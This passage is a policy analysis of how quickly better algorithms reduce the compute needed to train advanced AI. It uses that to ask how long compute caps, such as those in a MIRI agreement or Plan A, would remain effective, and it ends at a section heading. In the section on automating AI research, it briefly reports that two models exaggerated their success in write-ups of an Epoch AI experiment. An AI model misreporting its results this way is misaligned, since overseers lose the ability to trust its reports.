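Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the developer's methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a consistent method, average 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year. But this result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly fall, while the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a 20-fold fall.

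Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each of 12 levels of ability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The median line falls 16-fold a year. Scher's weighted average, which leaves out the three highest levels, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. The line for one level starts with Grok 3, a model on which xAI had used an enormous amount of compute, and falls about 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average is about 25-fold. Scher's best guess is 20-fold.

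In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews these studies and estimates that training needs fall about tenfold a year across all stages of training, though he presents this as a rough estimate that could easily change. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing 2024 research, and reports that experts disagree about how long such progress can last.

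| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training; excludes models known to be copied from stronger ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
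| Epoch AI essay, 2026 | All stages of training; a judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after someone first reaches it. Followers know the ability is possible and may have read how the first developer achieved it. They can also save a great deal of compute through distillation, which means training on the stronger model's answers. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models to isolate the effect of better methods. Scher included them because in practice followers will use whatever models exist.

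Catch-up is the right measure for a control aimed at terrorists, who only need an ability that somebody else already has. It is less suited to predicting the effects of a treaty that stopped all large training runs. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it makes existing abilities cheaper to reproduce but doesn't create new ones. Under such a treaty, followers would eventually run out of stronger models to copy, and catch-up would probably slow.

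The data are also poor. Many companies don't publish how much compute they use, so a trend line may rest on only two or three AI models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute needs kept falling at that rate for a year, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The statistical models avoid such absurd results but rely on strong assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption alone could make the paper's growth rate too high, by up to nine times, or too low.

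Developers may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes newer models look better than they are. Scher's figures leave out the extra compute that newer models use per answer because they reason at length first. Scher thinks this extra compute matters little for catastrophic risks, because a well-funded attacker can afford even expensive answers.

A critic in the discussion below Scher's post thought that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both took a lot of compute, accounted for Scher's results. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Scher and the critic agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. For the year to September 2026, the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold on Scher's measure, compared with Scher's 20-fold. These predictions are much closer together than the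 headline figures of three- and 60-fold, and they make ten- to 20-fold a more reasonable working range for catch-up.

### Improvements that need scale

Better algorithms alone can't easily explain a tenfold fall each year. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The Epoch AI essay suggests two explanations: developers now train on much better data, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs.

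Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation by trying to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper found for 2012–2023. They began with ablations, which measure how much a component contributes by removing or replacing it. In a small transformer, they changed components such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model as it learns) and the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but a transformer with all the improvements was only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, a kind of network common in language models before the transformer.

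For improvements they couldn't easily test, they used published estimates:

- about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text
- about threefold for better data
- about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces

The total comes to about 76-fold, well short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how quickly each improved with more compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so f rises with C. Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which corrected how developers divide compute between model size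 and training data, gives a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these make about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, compared with 2.5-fold a year for the 22,000-fold estimate.

The evidence that two inventions could account for most of a decade's progress is thin. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the comparison at 2023 compute budgets extrapolates about 100,000-fold beyond the data. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. The study leaves out reasoning models and other advances since 2023.

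The small-scale result has better support. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 follow-up by one of the same researchers, examines a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model's size, its training data and the score it must reach are fixed. Efficiency in the contest has improved by about 1.6-fold a year compared with GPT-2, close to what the earlier paper implies for runs of around 10^18 FLOP. Better data and better use of it might raise this to 2.2-fold. Some of the contestants' tricks probably wouldn't work on larger models.

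Sanderson and colleagues had already separated compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at large scale, from compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They estimate that two compute-dependent advances, the transformer and mixture-of-experts, gave efficiency gains of 20- to 50-fold and 7- to 11-fold. Each compute-independent advance they studied gave less than a twofold gain. When they tested some of these advances on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, two compute-dependent ones made the smaller model less efficient and had almost no effect on the larger one. Three compute-independent ones together gave a 3.5-fold gain on the smaller model but only 1.8-fold on the larger, so they may not be fully independent of compute.

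The two teams disagree about mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a constant twofold gain, but both find that the biggest improvements favoured developers with the most compute.

### Who counts as a large developer

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained most from better algorithms, while small ones have gained about as much from better algorithms as from cheaper hardware. This seems to favor chip controls. If the best new methods are of little use without thousands of chips, developers who can't get the chips will gain little from the methods.

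But the small developers in this comparison are very small. The experiments that show modest gains used around 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 30% of its top speed performs in about half a minute. The 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, at which the gains run into the thousands, would take about a month on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI agreement would leave unregistered. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would therefore count as a large developer and get most of the benefit of every method known in 2023.

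The finding matters more for what would happen after governments capped training. Suppose developers keep using today's transformers with mixture-of-experts, invent nothing, and use more compute each year. Their models will seem to become 63% more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but won't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the measured progress may be of this kind. A cap that stopped compute budgets from growing would end that part, and Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

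It is unclear how large that part is. The Epoch AI essay points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data was responsible. A compute cap would do little to stop people from collecting or writing better data.

How fast training needs fall may also depend on which ability a government wants to control. Better methods may save the most on abilities that used to take the most compute. Scher cites studies that found the price of running models fell faster at higher levels of ability. AGI would presumably be near the top of that scale, so an average across all tasks could understate how quickly its cost will fall once somebody has built it.

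### Whether cheap models catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by three of the researchers behind the Gundlach paper, argues that small developers will eventually do nearly as well as large ones (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026). It compares a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times more each year. The leader's model pulls ahead at first, but the gap later narrows.

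Training compute has diminishing returns. Developers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which can't fall below a certain floor because text is never fully predictable. The part of the loss above that floor shrinks slowly as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues found that for transformers this part is roughly proportional to C^−0.09, where C is training compute.

A simplified version of the argument uses C^−0.1. If hardware doubles in value for money every two years and better methods double efficiency every eight months, everyone's money goes four times further each year. After t years the meek developer has 4^t times the original effective compute, and the leader has (3.6 × 4)^t, or 14.4^t. If both start with a loss of 1 above the floor, the gap between them is

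4^(−0.1t) − 14.4^(−0.1t).

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | $600,000 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 10 | $370 million | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 15 | $220 billion | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Between years 5 and 15, the leader goes from spending 600 times as much as the meek developer to spending 220 million times as much, yet the gap in loss between them halves. Large developers can therefore gain most from better algorithms while small ones catch up. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute an invention saves, whereas *Meek Models* is about how much better the resulting model predicts text. Near the loss floor, even an enormous saving in FLOP can improve performance very little.

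*Meek Models* does conflict with the later paper's experiments in assuming that better methods help every budget equally. If methods improved by only 1.6-fold a year for the meek developer, as in the training contest, the developer would take about 17 years to reach the loss in the table's ten-year row. The actual time would be somewhat shorter, because cheaper hardware would gradually let the developer train at scales where better methods save more.

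A small gap in loss may also hide a large gap in ability. The researchers acknowledge that slight advantages can be decisive in contests such as games, and that their model may not apply to systems that learn from something other than human text. The convergence they find on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, occurs partly because scores cannot exceed 100%.

The date when a meek developer can train a model with a given dangerous capability, such as helping to make a pathogen, depends on how capable its own models are, not on how far they trail the leading ones. The MIT researchers therefore recommend developing safety procedures while only large companies have powerful models, and expect that governments will later have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as chips.

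### How much compute it takes to invent a better method

A cap on compute could also slow progress by leaving researchers without enough compute to test their ideas. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 inventions in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a cap as tight as GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have allowed about half of them.

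Half of the inventions may account for more or less than half of the progress. Josephson, who worked on the Sanderson paper, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. Many of them look useless or even harmful in small experiments, so a researcher without enough chips might discard them. Josephson therefore expects export controls to slow the discovery of major advances, though smaller ones would continue.

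Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI could improve, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though only a few organisations can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get.

The history of the two most important inventions supports both of them. Finding the Chinchilla rule required scale, since earlier researchers had got the balance between model size and data wrong partly because their test models were too small. The transformer didn't require scale, because its larger version already beat its rivals after training with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, by Sanderson and colleagues' figures, which one H100 could do in less than a day. The experiments leading up to it took more compute, but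 the MIRI agreement would require approval only for runs over 400 times the size of that one. A comparable invention could therefore be made under a strict compute cap, and only restrictions on research would have a chance of preventing it.

### Whether AI will speed up the research

People have done most of the research behind these rates. If AI systems took it over, training needs could fall much faster.

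AI companies report rapid growth in the work they hand over to AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* provides some outside evidence, reporting that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2% a year earlier.

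None of these figures measures how much gains in training efficiency are speeding up. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) comes closer. It tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method.

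AI therefore seems to be much better at helping with research than at producing the ideas that make training cheaper. Its help can still speed up the research, because researchers who spend less time on code can try more ideas. One test of two models is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no more chips or human researchers. In the model, progress lets AI do a larger share of research tasks and get more research done with the same chips, but new ideas also become harder to find. Tadepalli calculates a return for each of these two kinds of improvement, which is the number of times it doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are greater than 1. Both matter because even if AI could do nearly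 every task, research would be limited if the chips could run only a few copies, and even with plenty of copies, it would be limited by any tasks that people still had to do.

Tadepalli estimates from recent trends a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, though both estimates are very uncertain. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations where that rate is in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those where it is in the fastest fifth. So the disagreement over whether efficiency improves threefold or 60-fold a year also affects whether the rate will rise.

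Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and large training runs. This omission is serious if the best inventions pay off only at scale, because automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon have more ideas than they could test. The Epoch AI essay concludes for this reason that runaway progress is less likely than its author used to think. He still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in one year at about 15% if AI research is automated. Such a gain would reduce a training run of 10^26 FLOP to 10^21, which is small enough to need no approval under the MIRI agreement.

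Forecasters are similarly divided. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled general forecasters. The generalists raised their estimate to 18% when told to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

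Even a sudden acceleration wouldn't immediately help a group with a few hundred smuggled chips. It would probably begin inside one of the leading companies, which have the most chips for running automated researchers and good reason to keep their discoveries secret. Outsiders would benefit once the methods leaked or someone released a model that could rediscover them.

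## How long a compute limit would last

Two more numbers turn a rate of progress into a date. One is C, the compute that the first AGI needs. The other is U, the compute that an owner can gather without anyone monitoring it. If better methods make training g times cheaper each year, then after t years an AGI takes C/g^t FLOP. The limit stops working when this has fallen to U, which happens after

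t = ln(C/U) / ln(g) years.

The formula assumes that the owner knows the latest methods and can use them. It also treats g as constant.

### A worked example

Nobody knows C, so the 10^27 FLOP used here is only an illustration. U can be estimated from 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI agreement would leave unregistered. They could perform 10^24 operations in two years, though MIRI thinks someone might notice such a long run. If nobody did, C would be 1,000 times U.

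The table also includes two other owners. One runs 1,000 hidden H100s, also for two years, which gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The other runs a single consumer graphics card for a year, which gives about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1,000 hidden H100s | 16 H100s | One consumer card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.8 years | 17 years | 31 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 6.3 years | 11.6 years |
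| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 3 years | 5.5 years |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

The 1.5-fold rate comes from small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who could account for a gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years after excluding the benefits of scale. A 100-fold gain over that period is 1.52-fold a year, so 1.5 is roughly the ceiling for developers who stay at the scale of those experiments. Sixteen H100s running for two years far exceed that scale, so the top row is probably too optimistic for that much compute unless something slows research. The 60-fold rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. If the true rate for followers is 10- to 20-fold a year, the 16 chips would be enough after two to three years.

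These dates are when a run could begin, and the two-year runs would finish two years later. An owner could finish slightly sooner by waiting for better methods before starting. At the threefold rate, the owner of 16 H100s could start after 6.3 years and finish after 8.3, or start after seven years and finish eleven months later.

The choice of C matters less than the disagreement about g. Every limit in the threefold row would last 2.1 years longer if the first AGI took ten times as much compute, and 2.1 years less if it took a tenth as much. Depending on which estimate of g is right, a limit would either outlast several governments or fail before its inspectors were trained.

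### Lower thresholds and caps set by price

Governments could make the limit last longer by monitoring smaller clusters. Reducing U tenfold adds 5.7 years at the 1.5-fold rate, 2.1 years at threefold and one year at tenfold. This works only if inspectors can find those clusters, and MIRI already doubts they could reliably find clusters of 16.

The MIRI agreement's legal limits would also become dangerous with time. In the example, after ten and a half years at the threefold rate, the compute needed for an AGI would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a developer must seek approval, so nobody would have to hide the training run. The agreement tries to prevent this by restricting research into better methods, but MIRI accepts that it would be gambling that any illicit research couldn't make superintelligence possible within that limit.

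It also matters whether governments define the limit by performance or by price. The MIRI agreement counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip uses up more of an owner's allowance. Suppose it instead exempted any cluster costing less than $500,000, roughly the price of 16 H100s in 2025. U would then grow as hardware improved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put that improvement at about 1.3-fold a year for a fixed sum of money. The formula becomes

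t = ln(C/U) / ln(1.3g).

At the threefold rate, the limit would last 5.1 years instead of 6.3. At the 1.5-fold rate, it would last about ten years instead of 17, so careless wording shortens the limit's life most when algorithms improve slowly. The consumer card in the table has the same problem, because people who buy a card every few years get a faster one for their money. Allowing for this shortens the 31 years in the top row to 19.

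A compute limit would last even less time if inspectors looked for electricity use instead of chips. Scher and Thiergart report that the work a chip does per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If a hidden data centre could draw a fixed amount of power without being detected, the limit would last 4.4 years instead of 6.3.

Renting is a more immediate loophole. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, cloud companies often let customers use hundreds or even a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months. That is enough for about 10^24 FLOP and costs up to tens of millions of dollars. Customers can typically get the chips very quickly. A rule that covered only owners would leave U at about 10^24 for anyone with the money. To close the loophole, cloud companies would have to check what their customers were training.

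### Slower research, or much faster

The life of the limit, t, is inversely proportional to ln(g), so halving ln(g) doubles t. A research ban that slowed the yearly fall from threefold to 1.7-fold would extend the life of the 16-chip limit from 6.3 years to 12.6. Slowing the fall to 1.1-fold would extend it to 72 years.

A compute limit might do some of this by itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute slows both kinds of progress. Applied to OpenAI's projection of its compute, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The experimental evidence for the theory is limited,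 and the model does not allow for software improving itself ever faster without more chips.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A favoured restricting the supply of compute while letting research continue, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. For the 16 chips in the example, the yearly fall in training needs would have to slow to 1.6-fold to gain 15 years, or 1.26-fold to gain 30. Such a slowdown is possible if most progress depends on large experiments, but both rates are well below every estimate of the recent rate.

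Another participant doubted that officials could slow progress more than twofold by policing algorithms, because each country's regulator would be tempted to let its own companies bend the rules. This participant preferred destroying chips, factories and the machines that make chips, and thought the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. They also believed that most GPUs fail after about five years of use. If so, a hidden cluster of 16 GPUs would wear out before the limit failed at the threefold rate, unless its owner could replace them or left them switched off until they were needed.

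Research done by AI could make all these figures irrelevant. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI improved its own software in a feedback loop, measures based on computing power would quickly become outdated for the leading developers. Anson Ho thinks automated research might bring a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year, which would cut the compute needed from 10^27 to 10^22 FLOP. Anyone who had obtained the method could then finish the run in about a week on sixteen H100s.

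Limits on the compute used for research could postpone such a feedback loop. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, have an auditor check the figures, and shift compute from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping the share of compute spent on improving capabilities at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable agreement.

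### Whether training needs have a floor

The formula lets training needs fall forever, but training an AGI must take some minimum amount of computation. If that minimum is larger than U, the limit never fails. Researchers use the human brain to guess what the minimum might be, because it is the only available example of general intelligence.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, compares several ways of estimating the brain's computation. One method counts the signals that pass between neurons and multiplies by the number of operations needed to imitate each one. Another compares a fairly well understood part of the brain, such as the retina, with a program that does the same job. Most of the estimates fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is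 enough, and a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* uses the same figure.

At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. An H100's top speed is almost exactly the same as the brain's, so 16 H100s could do those 30 years of computation in about two years. The middle estimate of the floor therefore happens to fall right at the limit of what MIRI would leave unregistered.

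| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Computation in 30 years | 16 H100s would take | One consumer card would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 FLOP | 1 week | 3 years |
| 10^15 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | over 300 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | over 30,000 years |

If the bottom row is right, 1,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years even with perfect methods, and a limit on clusters could last as long as governments enforced it. Hardly any control on chips would survive if the top row is right.

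The computation in a human childhood may not be the minimum needed for AGI. The brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and keep the body alive. Engineers don't face these constraints and might need much less computation. The 10^20 FLOP that a reader of MIRI's post thought might be enough for superintelligence is 10,000 times below the middle estimate. But a baby's brain is already the product of evolution, and if developers had to repeat some of evolution's search, the minimum would be far higher. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy put the computation in that whole search at around 10^41 FLOP, beyond the reach of any conceivable cluster.

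Developers also may not get near the floor soon. In the discussion below *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether a secret project might leap ahead by building an AI that worked more like a brain. One of the scenario's authors replied that people have had a long time to think about such designs and have not succeeded, and that sudden improvements that work with little compute have been rare. This is a reason to doubt that a leap will happen in any particular year, but a poor reason to rely on none happening for several decades.

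### Plan A's ten years

In his summary of AI Futures Project's *Plan A* for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander allows longer than the plan's ten-year delay before university hardware becomes a danger. He warns that governments should get what they want from the agreement "before a few decades are up". The ten-year delay is not an estimate of how long compute stays trackable. Two other dangers are more pressing than university hardware.

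The agreement could collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one team member's estimate of a 50% chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and the agreement would have less than a one-in-three chance of surviving the 17 years that the slowest rate in the first table allows. If algorithmic progress is slow, political breakdown would therefore probably end the limit before better algorithms made it ineffective.

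The other is a secret government project. The scenario describes one with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. In the worked example, such a project could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a little over three weeks. The scenario nevertheless estimates that it would need more than ten years, because it would first have to find out how to build the AI, and the scenario assumes that research progress depends heavily on compute. It puts the project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the agreement, and its chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040 at roughly 10%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the overall risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement at around 20%.

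The formula gives the time until somebody can repeat a training run whose methods are known, while Plan A estimates how long it takes to discover those methods with few chips. The first period is much shorter, so Plan A's estimate of a decade offers little reassurance once an AGI exists and its methods have leaked.

Even the "few decades" for university hardware depends on slowing algorithmic progress. If a university has 1,000 H100s and an AGI takes 10^27 FLOP to train, the limit lasts 20 years only if the compute needed falls by no more than 1.15-fold a year. If an AGI takes 10^30 FLOP, the rate can be about 1.6-fold. Plan A aims for slow algorithmic progress, but the same author estimates that if the research is published, 38% of all progress would leak to secret projects in a usable form. Keeping researchers and auditors in long-term isolation would reduce this to 7%, but would mean telling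 the public almost nothing.

### The limits on supercomputer exports

The United States has tried to maintain a limit based on computing power before. From the early 1990s, it restricted exports of fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. The restrictions depended on a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). At first, the government defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS. It raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994.

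From 1996 the rules divided the world into four groups. Allies could buy almost anything, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. For a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India, sellers needed a licence to supply machines above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones. Sellers were largely responsible for working out whether a buyer was military or civilian. Within about a year, machines made by Silicon Graphics and IBM had turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the government before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS to countries in this group.

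Ordinary computers soon reached that level. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the restrictions, which Apple promoted in an advertisement showing tanks. Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit for this group of countries five times, to 190,000 MTOPS. That was 95 times the military limit of 1996, so the threshold had more than doubled each year on average. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

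Clusters, as well as faster processors, made it harder to control computing power by licensing individual machines. By the late 1990s, researchers were connecting ordinary computers to do much of a supercomputer's work, so a buyer could avoid the licence required for a powerful machine by buying a hundred weaker ones.

Official reviews criticised both the controls and the way the government relaxed them. The 1996 rules drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. It concluded that machines of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said in 1998 that the study offered little evidence for this and hadn't examined what countries of concern could do with the machines. In December 2000, the GAO called the system ineffective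 because it controlled individual machines and couldn't stop anyone from linking weaker ones. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure. Two years later, it found that the government had not properly justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

Governments would probably struggle to keep a compute threshold fixed while industry pushes against it. When the United States restricted computer exports, American manufacturers wanted to sell their machines, and officials had little reason to stop them once foreign buyers could get equivalent ones elsewhere. A limit on AI training would face the same pressure, with much more money at stake.

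But the supercomputer limits failed mainly because hardware improved, and faster chips would not overtake a cap counted in H100-equivalents. Better algorithms are the threat to such a cap, since they can erode it even if chips don't improve. The old rules also applied to exports of single machines, while American laboratories and companies could use as many as they liked. The MIRI agreement would cover every member's own clusters and add up the chips in each, so an owner couldn't avoid the cap just by filling a room with small machines.

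The products differ too. In the 1990s the processors in a powerful server were closely related to those in millions of office computers, so there was no practical way to keep them from anyone. Training a leading AI model still takes specialised chips from a few factories. Gaming cards are the exception, since they are sold by the million and can do the same arithmetic, though they are harder to link together.

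## Whether training can be spread over scattered hardware

Gaming cards are hard to combine for a large training run because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Thousands of scattered machines can have as much computing power as a data centre and still be useless for training one model. This helps compute controls because inspectors can look for the building that a large run needs. Newer training methods need far less data exchange, so they could weaken the controls even if nobody obtains more chips.

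### Why a large run normally needs one site

A leading model doesn't fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to train it. Developers therefore put different parts of the model on different chips and run many copies of the model, each on its own share of the data. Each copy computes how its parameters should change to fit the latest batch of text. Several times a second, the chips average these changes so every copy begins the next step with identical parameters, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains.

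Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections. The model has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 steps. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the data exchange after each step would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

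Data centres use special cables and switches to move data quickly between chips. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousandth of what the links between servers carry.

In ordinary training, every chip also has to wait for the slowest one. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The owner of a data centre can replace a broken chip and resume from a saved copy of the model, but this would hardly work with machines whose owners switch them off without warning.

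### How low-communication training works

The best-known way to reduce communication is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps. The sites then work out how far their copies have moved. If θ_old is the set of parameters they all started with and θ_m is the set that site m ends with, the average change over M sites is

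Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m).

The new shared model is θ_new = θ_old − αΔ. With α = 1, this is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than plain averaging. Every site then starts again from θ_new. If H is 500, the sites exchange 500 times less data than in ordinary training.

Developers can reduce communication further by sending less precise numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and keeping the rest for a later round. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, communicating every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten, and also using 4 bits per number instead of 32 would cut that to a little over one. These reductions are theoretical, since many of the techniques have not been tested together or at large scale.

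However, the copies drift apart while the sites work alone, so each averaging step is less effective. The original experiments found only a small loss of performance with 500 steps between averages, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase did the same damage, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a run in one data centre, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

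Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites train without waiting for one another. Each site sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that breaks down misses a few rounds and then catches up. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a model with 5 billion parameters, which simulated the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer. The system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional method that can drop broken chips, and the resulting models scored almost the same on text tests. In other experiments without simulated failures, it matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

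*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same links. These are good results for a few large sites under one owner, but they don't show how well the method works for much larger models or thousands of sites.

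### What decentralized runs have achieved

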